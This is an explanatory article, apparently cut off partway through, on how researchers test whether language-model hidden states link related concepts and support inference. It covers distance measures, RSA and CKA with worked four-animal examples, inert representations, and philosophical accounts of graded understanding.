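# Measuring whether learned representations link concepts usefully and support inference

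## What a learned representation is, and what would make it useful

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers for the words it receives, and each list is called a *representation*, or *hidden state*. Training produces whatever values help prediction, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. A list of numbers can serve as coordinates, so one can treat the representations of words or descriptions as points in a space.

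A space of this kind is more useful if the positions of "robin" and "penguin" reflect that both are birds, and if a fact about some animals can be correctly extended to others. A *concept* here is whatever lets a system treat different descriptions or instances as the same thing or kind, so that "robin" and "the small bird with the red breast" count as one.

### From text to a prediction

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses the sizes of a small model, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "seal" is the same in a sentence about the Arctic as in a sentence about envelopes.

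Context enters through the layers, a stack of processing steps that share a design but have different weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two operations in each layer. Attention moves information between positions. For a given token it computes a weight for that token and for every token before it, with the weights summing to one, and then adds up transformed versions of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. If "Arctic" came earlier in the sentence, the vector at "seal" can take up something from it. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

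new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as incremental refinement, since each layer adds its contribution to a running total that retains the earlier contents. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

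A model therefore has a separate space of points at each layer, and a relation that is plain at layer 10 may be absent at layer 2. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that a claim about how a network represents something is well defined only for a particular model, place in that model, definition of the feature and dataset. The additive design also lets an experimenter add their own vector at some layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and see what happens to the output.

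### Distance, cosine, direction and subspace

*Distance* is the ordinary straight-line kind. Subtract one point's coordinates from the other's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

*Cosine* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (2,1) and (4,2) have a cosine of 1, although the points lie √5 apart. Researchers often use "cosine distance", which is 1 minus the cosine. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses only the rank order of cosine distances, because earlier work had found that the values stop tracking differences in meaning once concepts lie far apart.

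A *direction* is the arrow from one point to another, found by subtracting the first point from the second. The best-known example comes from word vectors of the early 2010s, where the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If two pairs of words share a step in this way, one can complete "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies but below 30% on a larger one. Some features do not lie along a line. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, which suits a repeating sequence.

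A *subspace* is everything one can reach by combining a few directions, such as a line or a flat plane through the origin of a much larger space. A network can hold the same information about a concept in more than one subspace, so a description of one copy's shape may not fit another. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for gender in the vectors that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. Two standard methods found different subspaces, and gender was as easy to recover from either as from the full space. With one of the methods, plenty of information about gender also remained outside the subspace it found.

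### Three questions to ask of a space

We can judge a representation by whether it links related concepts, whether it supports inference to new cases, and whether the model uses it.

*Linkage* is the degree to which a representation places or connects related concepts in a way that reflects how they are related. Nearness is the obvious form, but there are others. Cowley and colleagues compared words for states of water with Celsius temperatures in the model gemma-2-2b-it. They took the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" and its counterpart, the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, and did the same for many other pairs. Matching steps were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, so no shared "warmer" direction joined the two domains. Yet the pattern was similar: steps that resembled each other among the water words tended to have counterparts that resembled each other among the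 temperatures. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. A check for nearness or for a common direction would have missed this link. (The method is a form of representational similarity analysis, or RSA, which compares spaces through their tables of pairwise distances.)

*Support for inference* is how well a representation lets us correctly apply what we know about some cases to others. The cases that matter most are those that weren't used to derive the rule being applied. For example, if a rule for telling land animals from sea animals was derived only from birds, we want to know how well it works on mammals.

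A model *uses* a representation when changing the representation changes the model's answers in the expected way. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says that something in a network counts as a concept only if it plays a causal role, with connections to some inputs and outputs and not to others. Her example is a single small vector that her group found in a language model. Adding it while the model processes a question about France produces "Paris", and adding the same vector for Poland produces "Warsaw". This is informative because the model could have stored each capital separately.

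### Four animals in two spaces

Showing that a space links concepts does not show that it supports inference. For example, suppose we reduce a model's hidden states for four animals to three numbers each. Robin and mouse count as land animals, and penguin and seal as sea animals.

| Animal | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| penguin | (0,2,1) | (0,2,1) |
| mouse | (3,0,0) | (3,2,0) |
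| seal | (3,2,1) | (3,0,1) |

Only the mammals have different coordinates in the two spaces. The distance from robin to penguin is √(0² + 2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24, in both. The other distances are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| robin and penguin | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| mouse and seal | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| robin and mouse | 3 | √13 ≈ 3.61 |
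| penguin and seal | 3 | √13 ≈ 3.61 |
| robin and seal | √14 ≈ 3.74 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| penguin and mouse | √14 ≈ 3.74 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |

In both spaces each bird's nearest neighbour is the other bird, and each mammal's nearest neighbour is the other mammal. A comparison of nearest neighbours would therefore rate the spaces equally good. The longer distances differ, so a finer comparison could tell A from B, but it would not by itself show which is better for what purpose.

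The important difference between the spaces is that a land/sea rule learned on the two birds also works for the mammals in space A but not in space B. Working this out requires a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from hidden states, so the calculation belongs in the discussion of probes.

### Information that a model holds and does not use

Suppose one layer of a network had the layout of space A. An observer could easily read the land/sea distinction from that layer and apply it to new animals, but the network's later layers might not. A representation is *inert* when an observer can read it out but it plays no part in the model's response to the task at hand.

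Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found what looks like a case of this. They assigned unrelated everyday words to the cells of a grid and gave four open models a long random walk across it, written as a sequence of words. The models had never seen the grid, so they could learn about it only from the prompt, with no change to their weights (*in-context learning*). As the walk grew longer, the hidden states for words from neighbouring cells moved closer together, and distances between hidden states increasingly matched the number of steps between cells.

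That is a clear success by the standard of linkage. The models could also continue the walk with a valid word, provided the continuation followed immediately. Performance dropped when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its own reply, only a few formatting tokens later, although the hidden states mirrored the grid about equally well in both set-ups. In a harder task, the researchers added examples of a rule such as "go two cells down" and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. Poor rule-learning cannot fully explain this, because some of the models passed 75% when the prompt included each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations were largely inert. They also tested leading closed models that write out their reasoning step by step, which had some success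 but were not reliable.

These results, like most in this area, are hard to report as a plain yes or no. The correlation of 0.62 between water words and temperatures is well above chance but well short of perfect agreement. A rule may carry over to most new cases but fail on a particular group. The model seems to have used the grid representation when it answered immediately, but much less after a short interruption. Even within one model, the result can depend on the relation. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear representation linking countries to their capitals but none linking companies to their chief executives, and the difference tracked how often the two names occur together in text. So "the model links these concepts" is always shorthand for a claim that specifies which layer, which concepts and how much.

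### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

Models are usually judged by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but the people who rely on a model mostly ask it other things. Llama-3-70B scored 93.0% on a set of difficult grade-school science questions. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with scores like this had difficulty with its tasks in invented languages, and argues that at least some benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to test. Much stronger models show a similar gap between benchmark scores and performance on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's benchmark index, met its standard for its own employees.

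Correct outputs also don't show how a network produced them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that generate exactly the same image, some produced by an evolutionary search and others trained by gradient descent, the standard method. The evolved networks were mostly orderly inside, while the conventionally trained ones had a disorganised structure that the paper calls fractured and entangled. Large language models may have the same kind of structure, but this is a conjecture. If they do, Kumar and colleagues expect it to harm generalization in ways that tests of the original outputs would not detect.

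## Accounts of understanding that come in degrees

Two systems can give the same answers through different internal processes. Whether they understand equally well depends on what understanding is, so a researcher needs some view on that before choosing what to measure. Philosophers commonly start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. This allows for degrees, since a person can see more or fewer of the connections. Theories differ on what "seeing" a connection means and on whether a machine could do it.

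### What a system contains and what it can do

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort theories of understanding into two main families. On a *model-based* account, understanding means having the right internal states, such as a representation of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. On an *ability-based* account, it means being able to do the right things, such as make predictions or work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

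They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of past observations and returns the recorded distance. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is gravitational acceleration, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observations, so EQUATION can be less accurate on the cases in the table. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%.

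If test performance *constitutes* understanding, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If performance is only *evidence* of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, we can weigh it against other evidence, including the fact that EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not. So two scientists could agree on every fact about these programs and still rank them in opposite orders.

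An ability-based account doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP, though. For a time that isn't in the table, EQUATION still gives a good answer, while LOOK-UP gives none. So both kinds of account provide a reason to test new cases. They differ more over what makes understanding *deeper*. On a model-based account, Newton's laws are a deeper model than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's. On an ability-based account, understanding is deeper when a system succeeds more reliably or over a wider range. A system could improve on one of these scales without improving on the other.

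Accounts based on internal representations have trouble with systems that encode information but don't reliably use it. If brain scans showed that a student's brain encoded information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying the law, we would hesitate to say that the student understood it. The word grids that Lepori and colleagues studied raise the same problem, since the models' hidden states mirrored the grid but the models often failed to use it. Ability-based accounts have a different problem, which is that any test covers a finite number of cases, and somebody has to decide which general ability those cases reveal. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Internal evidence can help to settle this, so it is useful even to a researcher who cares only about abilities.

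Chen and colleagues recommend stating which system is under discussion, what it is supposed to understand and which notion of understanding is meant, without favouring any one notion. That seems right but incomplete. The two problems also suggest a combined standard, on which a system understands to the extent that it has suitable internal structure and uses it to get new cases right.

### Compression as a measure of degree

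Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a standard of this combined kind. A system understands some property of a target, such as where Mars will appear in the sky, insofar as it meets these conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks real regularities that bear on the property, and does not just memorise cases.
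- Stable *bridge principles* connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
- The system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions.

In a neural network, bridge principles include the rules that turn a situation into input numbers and the rules that turn output numbers back into a claim about the situation. Freeborn requires that the system itself run these rules automatically, in a form its designers settled before deployment. A researcher who later trains a probe and reads the position of Mars from the hidden states has found evidence that the information is there. But the probe isn't part of the system, so its success doesn't count as the system's.

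The account becomes graded through the idea of compression. A regularity is real, on this view, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list and that also supports prediction. In symbols, a hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one still has to write down once the hypothesis is known.

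In addition modulo 113, for example, one adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The instruction "add, then keep the remainder" takes a tiny fraction of that, and there are no exceptions to store. In Freeborn's sense, a system that memorises the table has no understanding because it achieves no compression, one with a few rough shortcuts has some, and one with the rule has a great deal.

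Compression alone is not enough for understanding, because a system can compress its training data using the wrong regularity. An image classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them, and so fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness, which checks that predictions stay the same under changes that should make no difference, such as a different background or notation. The wider the range of such changes a system can withstand, the more it understands.

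He also trained a small network on 60% of the sums modulo 113. It soon got nearly all of these right, but for a long time it did badly on the sums he had held back. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. It seems to depend on weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights and so favours simpler solutions. In earlier experiments, networks trained without weight decay only memorised their training examples.

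### Why the understanding may be fractured

Most subjects have no single neat rule like this, and most training does little to favour one. Freeborn proposes the *fractured understanding hypothesis*, that networks often do understand their targets, but in pieces. A network may have many local rules that each work for some inputs, and it may fail abruptly at the boundaries between them. Its internal variables may not match the natural variables of the subject, and it may rely on cues that hold only in the training data. He argues that this is likely because training can easily reach a patchwork of local rules and, once the error is low, little pushes the network to reorganise. The hypothesis resembles Kumar and colleagues' conjecture about fractured and entangled representations.

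One of his illustrations uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A first network learned the planet's longitude and latitude as curves over time. It reproduced the recorded positions and captured real patterns, including the planet's periodic backward loops across the sky, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit. A second version had to pass its predictions through a built-in model of planets moving on ellipses. It estimated an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096. The modern figures are about 687 days and 0.093.

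Freeborn supplied the ellipse himself, so this is weak evidence about what networks discover on their own, but it illustrates how a model can fit the observations well while lacking the structure that unifies them. His other cases are also small and well defined. He leaves language models for later work, where he would want to ask separately whether a model understands language and whether that gives it any understanding of the world. The hypothesis therefore remains a conjecture for language models. If it is true, an average score will be misleading because it doesn't show where good performance stops, which is what we most need to know.

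### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply to language models the idea that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects, and tie each to a kind of mechanism that researchers have found inside networks.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. The mechanism is a direction in the space of hidden states. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. Hidden states had high values along it when the input was a picture of the bridge or text that mentioned it, in various languages and under various descriptions. The highest values occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers set the value to ten times its normal maximum and asked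 the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts in ways that reflect how things happen to be. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge happens to be in San Francisco, whereas being a mammal is part of the concept of a cat. The main mechanism is the feed-forward step. In an idealised version, the first matrix combines the directions for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one value. The non-linear function lets that value through only if it is large enough, and the second matrix then adds the direction for "in San Francisco" to the hidden state. Real networks spread this over many overlapping directions, but experiments that interfere with the feed-forward layers support the general picture. Some small networks can also track facts that change, such as the position in a board game.

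*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. The mechanism is a *circuit*, a group of components that together carry out a reusable computation. The clearest example comes from Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how a small network adds modulo 113. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that a becomes the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k. It then adds the angles with standard identities such as

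cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and gives each possible answer c a score that behaves like

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13. Then a + b − c is exactly 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1. The network needs no separate step for taking the remainder, because an angle that goes past a full turn comes back to the start. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better but produce false peaks elsewhere. The network adds up the cosines for five different values of k, so that only the right answer scores well on all of them.

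The tiers describe mechanisms, and one model can have mechanisms from all three as well as memorised text. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". To complete a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, a Claude model used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that linked Jordan to basketball. In some models, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can outweigh it. Finding a high-tier mechanism therefore doesn't show that it produced a given answer.

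### Meaning as a role in reasoning

These accounts draw on an older theory called *conceptual-role semantics*. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines it as the view that the meaning of a representation is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. He traces it to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. Wittgenstein equated a word's meaning with its use among people, and conceptual-role semantics adds what a symbol does inside a brain or a computer.

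For concepts, this means that each one is defined by the inferences it licenses. We can infer from "this is a robin" that it is a bird and that it probably flies. A system that drew no such conclusions would not have our concept of a robin, however often it produced the word. Block includes counterfactual roles as well as actual ones, so the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances also matter. This gives a philosophical reason to intervene on hidden states, since intervening is a way to find out what would have happened.

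In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport defends the strong view that the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system of expressions. Taken literally, this implies that any difference between two systems changes the meaning of everything in them, and that no two people ever share a concept exactly. One response is to treat sameness of meaning as a matter of degree and ask how closely the pattern of relations in one system matches the pattern in another. RSA makes a similar comparison using distances. But distance fails to capture inference in at least one respect, because it is symmetric. "Robin" is as far from "bird" as "bird" is from "robin", but we can infer that a robin is a bird and not that a bird is a robin.

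An early dispute about GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was over whether appropriate connections between words are enough for a model to have concepts. Some people argued that they are, and that GPT-2 therefore had concepts. When given a sentence in which Indiana Jones ducks to avoid being decapitated and prompted for the meaning of "decapitated", GPT-2 mostly produced phrases about cutting off or killing, but rarely mentioned a head. On this view, its concept of decapitation was roughly right but lacked an important link to heads.

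Others replied that GPT-2 couldn't reason with whatever it had. It once wrote a sentence that supported recycling because recycling does not help the environment, then opposed recycling by the end. It also tended to give similar probabilities to a sentence and its opposite, such as that people do, or don't, need air conditioning on a hot day. People who can define a word and use it correctly can usually reason with it too, so these abilities are good signs of understanding in people, but the same may not hold for a machine. The two sides agreed on most of what GPT-2 could do and differed mainly over the word "understand". GPT-2 had linked recycling with the environment, but the link supported very little inference because it wasn't consistently positive or negative.

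### Concepts as regions of a space

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a more geometrical theory, which he set out in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He starts from dimensions along which things can be more or less alike, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. An object is a point in the resulting space, and a natural property, such as being red, is a *convex* region. A region is convex if, for any two points x and y inside it, every point on the straight line between them is inside it too. In symbols, the region must contain

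tx + (1 − t)y for every t between 0 and 1

A filled disc is convex and a ring is not, because a line across the ring passes through the hole. For colours, convexity means that if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too.

Convexity is useful for learning, because anything between known examples of a concept must also belong to it. It also fits the psychological finding that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. Suppose each concept has a *prototype*, or most typical point, and every object belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, the points nearer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A concept's region is the overlap of several such sides, and it is always convex because each side is convex and an overlap of convex regions is convex. An object's nearness to the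 prototype gives its degree of typicality.

Gärdenfors was describing human concepts, and the coordinates of a hidden state are not qualities like hue or brightness. But it is still possible to move in small steps between two hidden states that belong to the same concept and count how many of the points along the way keep the label, and researchers have run tests of this kind on networks. The result depends on the path between the two states. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. The straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the circle, where there are no days, so moving around the circle gives a more sensible answer.

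### From degrees to levels

A continuous scale is hard to apply if nobody can say what a score of 0.6 means. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) tried to divide such a scale into levels for the narrow subject of understanding algorithms. One of their two test cases was Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3, the last remainder before 0.

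| Level | What the person or system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Give the steps as well as the answer | Show the working for 462 and 948 |
| 3. Representation | State the method in general | Write code that works for any two integers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 (it is 34) |
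| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out what follows from changing the method or the input | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds divisions (it does not: 3 and 2 need two, but 6 and 2 need one) |

The scale is ability-based because it defines each level by what the person or system can do. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could pass the first three levels, so they count only the last two as deep learning in the educational sense. They tested the scale on 23 students who said they understood the algorithm they were tested on. Average scores fell steadily from the first level to the fifth. Doctoral students beat undergraduates on the top two levels, while the differences on the lower three were not statistically significant. These results are consistent with the levels tracking depth of understanding, although the sample was small.

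The order held up less well for machines. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall, but it did better at writing code (level 3) than at working through examples (level 2), while the students did the opposite. Another task used an algorithm that finds the largest possible flow through a network by adding one route at a time. Reid and Vempala asked for a network on which the algorithm would need exactly six routes. Six of the nine students who got this question described six parallel routes, and the other three didn't attempt it. None of the GPT models' networks needed six.

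These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The reversed order matters more than the scores because a teacher can usually assume that a student who writes correct code for an algorithm can also carry it out by hand, but that assumption has to be tested separately for a language model.

### Does meaning need contact with the world?

A model trained on text has processed the word "strawberry" alongside millions of other words, but it has no experience of strawberries. Critics argue that such a model could learn every relation among words and still not know what any of them is about. According to Chen and colleagues, some think the model lacks perception and action, and others think it lacks the intention to communicate. The classic illustration is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages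 by following a rule book. Searle concludes that correct answers are possible without understanding.

One reply is that the contact can be indirect. People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him, because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to someone who had. The texts in a language model's training data connect it to the same chain. Another reply to Searle is that the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the person in it does not. This fits Freeborn's decision to credit understanding to a complete system and not just its central component. Rapaport goes further and argues that relations among symbols are sufficient for meaning.

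The strength of the objection depends on the subject. Reid and Vempala note that one can write out an algorithm in full in a programming language, so text need not leave out anything about it. The objection applies much better to the taste of a strawberry. Many models now receive images as well as text, which gives them somewhat more direct contact with what the words describe.

No measurement of a model can answer one version of the objection. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another patient, also called Alex, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. The system would also give the same answers in both cases, so if it understands only the Alex it has met, that is entirely because of its history. Anyone who holds this view has to examine where the training data came from.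 Some philosophers add that certain kinds of understanding require subjective experience, which there is also no accepted way to measure.

### Does a correlation amount to a representation?

Any system that predicts well will contain values that correlate with whatever produced its data. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with a climate model that may have no variable for jet streams, though someone with the right background knowledge could recover them from its state. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, which raises doubt about whether a language model understands what we can recover from its hidden states.

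The usual reply is that correlation is not enough. The internal state should also respond specifically to the thing it supposedly represents and help cause the system's successful behaviour. Some philosophers also require that the state have the *function* of representing that thing, so that the state can misrepresent it. On one view, training supplies such functions because it selects internal states for their effects, much as natural selection does.

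The Golden Gate Bridge direction meets the demand for specificity, and changing it changed the model's answers. The most striking result, however, came from raising it to ten times its normal maximum. This shows that the direction can drive the output, but is weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use. A causal test also doesn't fully answer the climate example, since altering the simulated winds would alter the forecast too. This is presumably why Beckmann and Queloz also appeal to the format of the information. If a simple linear probe can recover a property, the network has already organized its hidden states around that property, leaving the probe little to compute.

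### Is the difference one of degree or of kind?

Some critics object to measuring understanding on a scale. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Adding entries would improve its score but would never make it a different kind of machine. If understanding differs in kind from look-up, then graded scores, like the 83% and 76% of the two falling-object programs, put unlike things on the same scale.

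Freeborn can reply that the right scale is compression, not accuracy. A bigger table is no improvement on that scale, because its length grows as fast as the data it covers, so memorising sits at zero. The sudden jump in accuracy on new sums during grokking need not mean that one kind of system has replaced another. When Nanda and colleagues examined their network during training, they found that the general circuit had formed gradually before the jump. Accuracy then rose as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

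The motley mix poses a harder problem for graded scores, because two models could get the same average in different ways. One might use a single decent rule that covers most cases, while the other uses a perfect rule for some cases and memorised answers for others. People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for simpler explanations, and that this is part of what makes human understanding trustworthy.

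Some evidence suggests that researchers can separate the ingredients of understanding. Merullo and colleagues removed the weights in a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model then did much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely intact. So a degree of understanding can be a meaningful quantity, provided that researchers report it separately for different mechanisms and types of case rather than as one number.

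The table below lists the measurements relevant to each account. The same result can matter a great deal under one account and very little under another.

| Account | What understanding or meaning depends on | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based accounts | Internal structure that matches the subject | Probes and comparisons of distances, with interventions to check for use |
| Ability-based accounts | Success over a wide range of cases | Tests on new and counterfactual cases |
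| Freeborn's criteria | A compact model that the system itself uses to predict | Stability when irrelevant details change, and estimates of compression |
| Beckmann and Queloz's tiers | Connections among descriptions, among concepts and among facts | A search for the mechanism at each tier, followed by interventions on it |
| Conceptual-role semantics | The inferences a representation takes part in, actual and counterfactual | Inference tests, and interventions that should change some conclusions but not others |
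| Conceptual spaces | Convex regions around prototypes | The share of in-between points that keep the same label |
| Reid and Vempala's levels | What one can do with an algorithm | Questions at all five levels, scored separately |
| Requirement of contact with the world | The right history | Records of training data and other inputs, since hidden states and answers cannot settle it |

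## Similarity comparisons: are related concepts near each other?

A simple way to check whether a representation links related concepts is to measure the distances between concepts and compare those distances with something else we know about the concepts. This requires no training and works for thousands of concepts at once, but it discards a lot of information because it reduces each pair of concepts to a single number.

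### From concepts to a table of distances

The researcher chooses some concepts and a way to present them, such as single words or descriptions. They run each concept through the model, take the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and compute the distance between every pair of hidden states. For n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 animals give 6 distances and 1,854 everyday objects give about 1.7 million.

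Researchers can compare these distances with people's similarity ratings, the number of steps between concepts in a taxonomy, or the distances in another model. People's ratings differ, so no model could match them all perfectly. Researchers use this disagreement to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best match one could reasonably expect.

RSA, which came from neuroscience, compares two tables of distances by their order:

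RSA(X, Y) = ρ(d_X, d_Y)

Here d_X lists the distances between all pairs in space X, and d_Y lists the distances between the same pairs in space Y. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each distance with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation. The two spaces can have different numbers of coordinates because the formula uses only the distances.

We can work this out for the four animals in spaces A and B. Tied distances each get the average of the ranks they cover, and the average of all six ranks is 3.5.

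| Pair | Rank in A | Rank in B | A minus 3.5 | B minus 3.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin and penguin | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| mouse and seal | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| robin and mouse | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| penguin and seal | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| robin and seal | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| penguin and mouse | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 8, and the squared differences add up to 16 in each space, so ρ = 8/√(16 × 16) = 0.5. The score is below 1 because the order of the longer distances differs between the two spaces. In A, the robin is closer to the mouse, which also lives on land, than to the seal, while in B it is closer to the seal.

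### Other measures, and what chance can produce

The main alternative to RSA is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It starts from coordinates, with one row per concept, and subtracts each column's average. In its simplest form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same pairs of concepts have large inner products in both spaces. For A and B it is 86/√(106 × 98), or about 0.84. The coordinate that separates birds from mammals contributes 81 of the 86 in the numerator, so the disagreement about land and sea hardly affects the result.

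Another option is to compute the share of each concept's k nearest neighbours that the two spaces have in common. With k = 1, A and B get a perfect score.

To interpret any of these scores, we need to know what chance would produce. To estimate this, a permutation test repeatedly shuffles the concept labels in one space and recomputes the score. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles when comparing models with brain activity and human judgements. With four animals, we can try all 24 labellings of space B.

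| Measure | A against B | Average over all labellings | Labellings that score at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.50 | 0 | 12 of 24 |
| CKA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 8 of 24 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 8 of 24 |

Four animals are too few to support a conclusion, but the table also shows that CKA can be high even when the spaces are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance score grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of examples, so wider models can look more alike by chance. RSA averages 0 under shuffling because it is a correlation. Depth can inflate all these measures, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. With two 32-layer models, they are reporting the highest of 1,024 scores, which may be high by chance.

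Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with shuffled data. They find a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. If the reported score is the highest across many layer pairs, the score for each shuffle is also the highest across those pairs.

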